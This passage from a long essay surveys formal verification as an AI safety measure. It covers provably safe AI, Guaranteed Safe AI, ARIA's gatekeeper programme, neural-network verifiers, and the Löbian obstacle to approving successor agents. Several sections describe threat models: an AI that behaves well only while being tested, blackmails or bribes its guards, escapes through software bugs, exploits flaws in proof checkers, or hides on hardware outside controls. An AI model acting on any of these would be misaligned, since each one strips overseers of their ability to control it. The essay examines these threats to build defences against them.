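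5. If both are valid, the machine makes the DNA. Otherwise it does nothing.

If someone opens the case to bypass the check, sensors detect this and the hardware erases the cryptographic keys it needs to operate. If biologists discover a dangerous new virus, the contract has to change, and the meta-contract sets the procedure, which might require a vote or a proof that the new contract complies with local law.

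Tegmark and Omohundro want similar checks at the other stages of the attack. Data centres would run an AI program only if it came with a proof, and drones would need one to take off. AI chips could also require a constant supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could shut down AI systems by withholding the tokens.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to prove things about, so most of the deployed programs would be ordinary code. Networks would discover useful methods, and other software would turn these into code. In a toy example from *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), a network learned to add binary numbers, a program converted what the network had learned into Python, and a proof in Dafny showed that the result adds all numbers correctly.

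### Why a proof would bind a more capable author

Many ways of controlling an AI get weaker as the AI becomes more capable. It may learn to recognise tests and behave well during them. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard dangerous facilities. A proof check doesn't have this weakness, because even a superintelligent AI cannot write a valid proof of a false statement. People would only need to understand the specification and the checker, and one checker for the proof language Metamath has about 300 lines of Python.

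The argument assumes that the checker is correct, but a more capable AI is also better at finding bugs like the one that led Lean's kernel to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A 300-line checker has much less code to attack than Lean's kernel, but its users would still have to trust the definitions in the statement being proved.

The statement also has to be worth proving. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles launch only after someone enters the correct code would have been valid throughout, but it would not have ruled out an unauthorised launch.

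Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that only proof can make AGI safe. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AGI may find a way to do so.

This is right for a machine that we can describe completely, because we could in principle list every state it can reach. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion states, so a proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to find or check. A system may therefore be safe even if nobody can find a proof. The argument also covers only the machine as described, and an attacker has access to the real machine, which may differ from the description.

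### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, presents a broader framework that also allows guarantees weaker than a proof. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification.

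In PCC, the description of the processor serves as the world model. A processor either allows a memory access or doesn't, but the effects of most actions in the world are uncertain, so the guarantee for an AI may be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
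|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
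| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated attacks that use the system's internal states | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Current practice with AI models is mostly testing, which is at the lower levels. A high level for one part can't make up for a low level in another. For example, if a level 9 verifier uses a simulator that nobody can inspect, its proof applies only to the simulator's predictions.

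Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then

```
probability that it does so in reality  ≥  (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

With an error rate of one in a million, the guarantee after 1,000 steps is 99.9%, but with one in a thousand it is 37%. A system that takes one step per second would take 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes. The formula also requires the error rate ε to cover the situations that the AI brings about. An AI that searches for the best-scoring plan may choose plans because the model is wrong about them, and an error rate measured in ordinary situations would then be far too low.

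People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should check that the specification holds for all of them. If a model for a self-driving car lets pedestrians do anything, including jumping in front of the car, no way of driving is provably safe. If it leaves out something that pedestrians really do, the proof doesn't cover that case.

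Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations stop matching the model, a simpler backup system takes over. In a self-driving car, for example, the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop, because switching off the controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

### Objections from the physical world

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that neither proposal would soon produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. His first objection is that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for chemistry or biology. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover, but the result covered only errors in the software. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

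Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson points out that in 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

Dickson's second objection is that a model also needs data about the starting conditions. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even with a perfect model of physics, nobody could deduce whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They suggest inferring those facts from observations and allowing cautiously for uncertainty.

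Third, Dickson argues that harm is hard to define. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and it isn't clear whether a rule against misinformation should forbid that. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague. They add that an easily measured substitute may stop matching what people mean by the word once an AI optimises for it.

A proof also has to describe the machine that is being used. In PCC the consumer has the code and computes from it the formula to be proved, so the proof is about that code. But someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof can't easily confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections.

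Omohundro replied that engineers would design systems whose safety they can prove, and would not have to verify existing ones. He also rejected the claim that science lacks complete rules. In his view, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience, and each branch of engineering has its own models built on top of them. If a step between these levels has strong evidence but no proof, it can become an axiom, and people would have to watch for ways an AI might violate it.

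An older form of the objection is that physicists may revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that such a revision might make a proof based on current physics irrelevant. Omohundro's reply is convincing here, because a future theory is unlikely to change the predictions for a laboratory or a power station by much.

The reply is weaker on chemistry and biology. Knowing the basic laws isn't enough to calculate what a new virus does to a person. Scientists choose different simplifications for fluids, semiconductors and living tissue, and test them by measurement. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection to proofs about DNA, and compares what they would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

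Another answer, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome in advance. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

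Proofs about physical systems can be useful when the model is simple enough. In 2015, researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid collisions. The US aviation authority has since adopted it. The model assumes that aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. Engineers can test these assumptions and estimate how often each one fails.

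### The forecast for 2026

Omohundro also reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, and believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The theorem-proving forecast was correct, and somewhat cautious. By August 2026, the prover Aleph had solved every problem in PutnamBench, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI agents have also verified thousands of lines of Microsoft's cryptographic code, for a few dollars per line.

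This progress largely removes the objection that producing so many proofs would be impractical. However, Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification before it became superintelligent. The evidence on specification is mixed. Models now write formal statements quickly, but in Shashank's test fewer than half of the statements had the intended meaning. AI can also translate an existing scientific model into Lean, which makes the model easier to use in proofs but no more accurate. Proving theorems also does not provide measurements of a person's cells or a definition of harm.

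Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that there are limits in principle to specifying correct behaviour. One is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This limit matters less here, because in these proposals the AI searches for the proof and the consumer only checks it. Young's other arguments, which concern information and physical engineering, are closer to Dickson's.

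### A sorting routine and a molecule

Suppose that an AI asks for permission to run a sorting routine, and then for permission to make a new molecule. A small program could check either proof, but the premises are very different:

| | Sorting routine | Molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The output is the input in order, and the program uses only its own memory | The molecule will not harm people |
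| Model | What each processor instruction does | How the molecule acts in cells, organs and the environment |
| Starting conditions | None to measure, because the proof covers every list | The dose, health and genes of everyone exposed |
| Definitions | "In order" and "permutation" are exact | "Harm" depends on use and judgement |
| Who can check the premises | A programmer with the processor's manual and a chip to test | Specialists, with experiments that cover only some cases |

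A normal dose of paracetamol relieves pain, while a large one can destroy the liver. Any proof that paracetamol is harmless would need an assumption about how much people will take, which the machine that makes the molecule cannot control.

The AI could instead ask for permission under a narrower rule, for instance that a DNA sequence must have no long stretch in common with any pathogen on a published list. Anyone can check this rule by comparing text, so the synthesiser can do it itself and the AI doesn't have to send a proof. The synthesiser's own software does need a proof that it compares sequences correctly and never synthesises one without comparing it first. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and a dangerous sequence unlike anything on it would pass.

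Defenders say the proposals were meant for narrow rules of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues do list synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that don't need complex specifications. But Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that any biochemical designs AI systems produced would be "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's objections apply fully to that claim.

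### Proving the software around an AI system

A more modest proposal is to prove properties of the software that surrounds an AI system, not of the AI's effect on the world. Engineers could verify the program that confines an agent to its own files, the firewall between it and a power station, and the code that checks passwords. These proofs need a model of computers and networks, which people already have. They would prevent an AI from escaping or breaking in through a bug in the verified code, but not from giving harmful advice through a channel it is allowed to use.

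In his exchange with Dickson, Omohundro similarly described his own aim as protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to write verified software, but says this cannot replace other work on AI safety.

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began as an attempt to build the system that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, with Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA (2025) planned a "gatekeeper" that would combine a formal world model, safety specifications and AI components to control what other AI systems could do. According to ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), frontier AI would remain inside a secure facility and produce narrower applications, each with a mathematical guarantee for its intended use.

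In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have developed the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the planned capabilities would probably soon exist anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their data over the internet.

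ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because the programme had counted on the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available, and this turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can run equally capable AI without one. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now wants to make society more resilient to AI by producing verified software and hardware much faster.

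This problem is even more serious for Tegmark and Omohundro, whose plan needs a worldwide standard for powerful hardware. In the debate with Dickson, Omohundro accepted that an AI hiding on hardware outside the system could be a huge problem, and that the risk would be highest before the system was complete.

By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The team on one of the earlier projects, about pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and begun working with companies to test its methods. ARIA's account of the programme includes plans and prototypes like these but no measured results from a working gatekeeper. The programme ends in late 2027, and most of the cybersecurity work has only just begun.

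Dalrymple has become less hopeful about full guarantees. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports him saying that they may not arrive in time and that the most realistic course is to control and reduce the harm.

### Agents that exchange code

Proofs about software could also let AI agents use each other's programs. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a former PhD student of Necula starts from the film *The Matrix*, in which a computer loads kung fu into the hero's brain. AI agents could acquire skills in this way by copying code, but the buyer needs protection against a seller who wants to take control of it. The essay divides the buyer's work between a Skeptic, which decides whether to accept a new module (with PCC, by checking a proof), and an Archivist, which fits the module into the agent's existing software.

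A Skeptic that checked only signatures would be easier to fool. For example, a new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and added malicious code that ran only in certain circumstances related to bitcoin. A signature can confirm that such code came from the official maintainer, but in this case the maintainer was the attacker. The agent could also run the module in a sandbox, but if the module misbehaves, often all the sandbox can do is stop it.

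The buyer could ask for three kinds of proof. The most demanding shows that the module computes exactly the right results. A proof of isolation shows only that the module doesn't interfere with the rest of the agent, for example by using memory it has no right to. The third kind shows that the module doesn't leak information through side channels such as running time. Researchers have built substantial prototypes for all three. The essay describes a possible market in which agents sell improvements even to competitors who distrust them.

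This proposal avoids most of Dickson's objections, because the buyer has the code and the proof concerns only software. The sellers may be hostile, so the buyer needs a checker without soundness bugs. It also needs a specification of what it is buying, which is easy to write for a faster sorting routine. For a module that diagnoses illnesses, nobody can define in logic the correct diagnosis for every patient. The seller could prove that the module doesn't interfere with the rest of the agent, but the buyer would have to test it on real cases to find out whether its diagnoses are accurate.

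## Proofs about trained networks and about an AI system's successors

A module that diagnoses illnesses would probably contain a neural network, and nobody derives a network from a specification. A network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them so that the outputs for a large set of examples come closer to the right ones. A programmer who derives a loop step by step also gets an invariant that explains why the loop works. Training may produce weights that give good answers, but it doesn't produce an invariant or a derivation, so anyone who wants a proof has to look for one afterwards.

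### Local robustness

Nobody can define in logic which images show a cat, so researchers usually prove a more modest property, called local robustness. It means that small changes to one particular image do not change the network's answer. If x is the image and c its correct class, the formula is

```
for every image x′:
    if |x′[i] − x[i]| ≤ ε for every i,
    then score(c, x′) > score(j, x′) for every class j ≠ c
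```

A common choice of ε is 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images, too many to test.

### Bound propagation

Verifiers instead start with the range of each input and calculate a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the property is true.

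In many networks, each neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), where x lies between 0 and 1, and a later neuron subtracts the second from the first. The difference is always 0. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, gives it the range from −1 to 1, because it tracks only the range of each neuron and not the fact that both depend on the same x. This imprecision accumulates from layer to layer, until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

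Better methods keep track of the shared input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) writes an input between 0 and 1 as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Both neurons then have the value 0.5 + 0.5e, and subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0.

This is harder if x can also be negative, because ReLU bends at 0 and no single straight line describes it. For x between −1 and 1, a verifier can enclose it between two lines:

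```
a × x  ≤  ReLU(x)  ≤  (x + 1) / 2        for any a from 0 to 1
```

With a = 1/2, these lines limit the difference to the range [−1/2, 1/2], which is half as wide as the interval result but still wider than the exact answer of 0. To get the exact answer, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, a method called branch and bound. If x ≤ 0, both neurons are 0, and if x ≥ 0, both equal x, so the difference is 0 in each case. If 50 neurons need splitting, there can be 2⁵⁰ cases.

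No method is likely to avoid such growth for every network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a test that turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each network has a permitted input that produces the required output exactly when its formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

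### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The winner of the competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on five of the tests:

| Network | Weights | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
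| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of the properties to be proved about it allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller but were harder to verify. They multiply intermediate results by each other, which linear bounds handle badly. The people who set the transformer test had also removed the images that a simple method could verify.

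The ACAS Xu properties are closer to an ordinary specification because they cover whole ranges of flight situations, each described by five numbers, instead of the neighbourhood of one example. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days or never finished. The winner now settles all of them within a limit of about two minutes each.

A proved formula can be far from what people care about, as with the sentence classifiers. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers a box of such lists around those of some paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model, or a paraphrase whose list falls outside the box.

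Training a network to be robust also makes it less accurate. One network, trained to be easy to verify, classified 83.5% of a set of small test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it stays correct for 66.0% of the images when each brightness value can change by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%.

A verifier that reports a property as false has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports a property as true supplies no proof that someone else can check. The organisers rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties were true. It may be right, but this test contains almost no false properties that could expose a mistake, and in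 another test the organisers penalised ACT on 7 of the 8 false properties. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues name requiring tools to produce proofs as a longer-term goal, which would give the tools the producer's role in PCC.

### Language models

Nobody has proved a useful property of a whole modern language model. Memory is one limit, because the usual methods need all the weights and bounds on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques from model training to split the weights and bounds across several processors.

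Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the first end-to-end results for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. They consider small changes to the numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word). By their calibration, these changes cover only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result applies to no real text except the original. Their calculation also uses an error estimate based on samples and enlarged by a safety factor, whereas a strict proof needs a guaranteed limit. They looked for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none.

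With larger changes, the property is often false. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a dictionary synonym, and GPT-2 predicted a different next token 21% of the time. A better verifier can't help in those cases because the property is false. Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately in their proofs about GPT-2's internals. To combine these into a proof about the whole model, each layer's proven output range must fit inside the input range assumed for the next. At one layer they examined, the assumed range was still about five times too small.

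### Proofs that use an explanation

A verifier given only the weights has to treat the network as an arbitrary calculation, but someone who understands how the network works might find a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

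The researchers first worked out the method the networks had learned. A network divides its attention among the four numbers, then copies each number to the output in proportion to the attention it gets. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, so the network usually outputs the largest. But if the numbers are 20, 19, 19 and 19, the 20 gets only about 53% of the attention.

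The theorem to prove is that the network is right on at least some percentage of all inputs. As in ExoBPF, most of the argument needs proving only once. Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a percentage from a network's weights, and prove that this percentage is never too high for any network of this design. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof. They built 102 versions, including these:

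| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Try inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of the attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. It works because the order of the numbers hardly affects the network's output, so a few simple inputs can represent many others. The shorter proofs guarantee much lower accuracy, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

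The loss comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Suppose there are 100 of them, each able to shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 1. But a short proof doesn't include a check of how they combine, so its bound must allow for a total of 10. In a network with many layers, each layer can enlarge the errors from the one before, and the proved accuracy soon falls to zero. Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

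*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers that use compact proofs, one by Wu and colleagues (2024) and one by Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The first is about networks that learn the multiplication table of a small group, such as the group of all rearrangements of five objects. That group's table has only 14,400 entries, so one can still test every input.

To explain a layer of a network, researchers often train a second network that imitates it using features with readable labels. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far such an imitation can differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms. Special training reduced the limit by about 90% at one layer. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20, so an auditor who relied on the labels might read a different explanation after a harmless change of wording.

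### Translating a network into code

Tegmark's plan to turn what networks learn into verified code would avoid proofs about the networks. He argues that cats can't write down anything they know and that people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a superintelligent system could write down much of its knowledge as safe code.

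The plan works best on a task like finding the largest of four numbers, where the translated program is a single line, correct on every input, and easy to prove. But nobody needs the network to write this program, because the specification already defines what to compute. The plan is most valuable between these extremes, where people can state what they want but don't know how to achieve it. Tegmark's example is a new algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station. Physics supplies at least an approximate specification, and the algorithm's origin doesn't matter if the code passes the check.

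No such specification exists for recognising an illness in a scan. One could require the code to agree with the network, but then the code would copy the network's mistakes. A network is already a program, and rewriting its millions of multiplications in another language makes them no easier to verify. The translation helps only if a much shorter description exists, and the conjecture gives no reason to expect one. People are intelligent, but they still can't write down how they recognise a face.

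*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) tries the idea on one small skill in a model the size of GPT-2. The model has to decide whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani replaced the part of the model that looks for the opening mark with a short program, adjusted how the program's result feeds into the rest of the model, and verified the resulting circuit on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Running the circuit on every prompt could confirm most of this, but the solver also proved that small disturbances to the circuit's final internal values never change the decision.

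Somani first tried to verify circuits found in the trained model, but they were never exactly right beyond the examples used to find them. He concluded that he had to rebuild the circuit in a form he could verify, so his proof covers the rebuilt circuit and not the original model. For the almost identical task of matching brackets, the circuit was exact only when it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. If skills this simple are so spread out, translating a whole language model piece by piece looks very difficult, and having a model write new code for a clear specification is far more promising.

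### Approving a successor

The system that produces an untrusted program can also be the one that runs it. For example, an AI system might be allowed to replace itself with a new version only if it first proves the new version safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an idealised form of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents take an action only after proving that it serves a given goal, which we can take to be safety. We call the current agent A₁, its successor A₂, and the axioms and rules they both use T.

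A₁ can't examine A₂'s future actions one by one, because A₂ will meet situations that A₁ cannot foresee. A₁ has to reason about how A₂ chooses:

```
1.  A₂ takes an action b only if T proves safe(b).
2.  If T proves safe(b), then safe(b).
3.  So every action that A₂ takes is safe.
```

The first line follows from A₂'s code. The second is the claim that if T proves an action b safe, then b is safe. A₁ must prove this for every b, using only T. This requirement seems harmless, since A₁ already relies on T for its own actions.

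### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like T can't prove its own soundness in this way. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □S → S, where □S means "T proves S", then T proves S.

The proof uses three facts about any reasonable system that includes arithmetic:

```
(a)  If T proves A, then T proves □A.
(b)  T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
(c)  T proves □A → □□A.
```

It also uses a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to □L → S. In words, L says "if T proves this sentence, then S". Gödel showed how to build sentences that refer to their own provability. Now assume that T proves □S → S. Then T also proves each of these lines:

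```
1.  L → (□L → S)         from the definition of L
2.  □L → □(□L → S)       from 1, by (a) and (b)
3.  □L → (□□L → □S)      from 2, by (b)
4.  □L → □□L             by (c)
5.  □L → □S              from 3 and 4
6.  □L → S               from 5 and the assumption
7.  L                    from 6 and the definition of L
8.  □L                   from 7, by (a)
9.  S                    from 6 and 8
```

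For A₁, S is the statement "b is safe", where b can be any action, including the release of a deadly virus. If T proved line 2 of A₁'s argument for every b, it would prove that every action is safe, and A₁ would have no protection. If T is sound, it can't prove line 2 for a dangerous action. A₁ must then refuse to build A₂, even though A₂ is exactly as careful.

If S is 0 = 1, then □S → S states that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy similar conditions and become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

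Real machines search only proofs up to some length, but the obstacle remains. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, provided the limit is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that this version holds under weaker assumptions about how efficiently the system can verify its own proofs.

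### Stronger theories and probabilities

One reply is to give A₁ stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ be T together with the axiom "if T proves S, then S" for every sentence S, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂. But that successor can approve only one that uses T₁, and after three replacements the agent uses plain T and can't approve a successor that also uses T. Starting with a higher theory in the sequence allows more replacements, but still only a finite number.

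Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver (2013) describes two such constructions in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded such methods as only a partial answer.

Fallenstein and Kumar put the idea into software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), using HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). They defined HOL inside HOL4 and proved a principle of the form "if HOL proves S, then S". Löb's theorem allows this because they assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an extremely large infinite set, and the HOL in the statement does not include that assumption. An agent that makes the assumption can therefore trust one that doesn't. To cover a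 sequence of replacements, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets. Their work shows that a computer can fully check this kind of reasoning, but users have to accept much stronger assumptions than ordinary program verification needs.

Another reply replaces certainty with probability. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues proved that one can consistently assign probabilities to statements so that, whenever the probability of a statement S lies strictly between a and b, the statement that it does has probability 1. Such a system can describe its own beliefs to any precision, but not exactly. The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no practical way to calculate one. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that makes estimates from heuristic arguments could perhaps trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to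 it. No one can test this suggestion until it is much clearer how such a system would work. Small doubts also accumulate over many replacements, as small errors in a world model do in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a more basic objection. It argues that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation because it rests on assumed probabilities. The objection is correct for proofs about the world. It also applies to line 1 of A₁'s argument, because if A₂ is a trained network, nobody can yet prove from its weights that it acts only on valid proofs.

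### One fixed checker

The simplest reply is to keep one proof checker outside all the agents and never let them replace it. A₂ and any later version that proposes its own successor must send the checker every proposed action with a proof that the action is safe.

Suppose A₂ proposes b and supplies a valid proof that b is safe. Someone who accepts T can check the proof line by line and reach the same conclusion. They don't have to assume that everything T proves is true, because they have the proof of this particular statement. Löb's theorem rules out a general guarantee about proofs that nobody has seen yet, but checking a supplied proof doesn't require one. PCC has always worked this way. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* applies the same rule to agents that buy code from each other, and the rule needs no change if the seller is an earlier version of the buyer.

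A₁ now has to verify only that A₂ can't act without the checker's approval. Engineers can ensure this by routing all of A₂'s outputs through the checker, without proving anything about A₂'s weights. The fiftieth successor can also use the same axioms as the first.

The statement "whatever the checker accepts is safe" still has no proof in T, so people have to accept it for other reasons, such as long experience with the axioms and a careful reading of the checker. A soundness bug would affect every generation of agents.

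Under this arrangement, A₁ also can no longer approve A₂ once and then let it work, which was the appeal of the original plan. Each action or program now needs its own proof. A₂ may be better than A₁ at judging what is safe, but it cannot act on that judgement until it finds a proof in T. Such a proof may not exist when the safety of an action depends on biology or on people's reactions.

Weaver considers a similar restriction, under which the second agent may prove theorems but not act, or a machine may rewrite only some parts of its own code. Proof assistants already have this structure. An AI system could replace its whole proof-search method without permission, since the checker would catch any mistakes.

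The checker itself can also change. If a new version is faster, the system can try to prove that the new version accepts only proofs the old one would accept. This is an ordinary claim about two programs, and proving it doesn't require T to prove its own soundness. But a checker with stronger axioms would accept proofs that the old one rejects. People would have to decide whether to trust the new axioms, since the old ones can't prove them sound.
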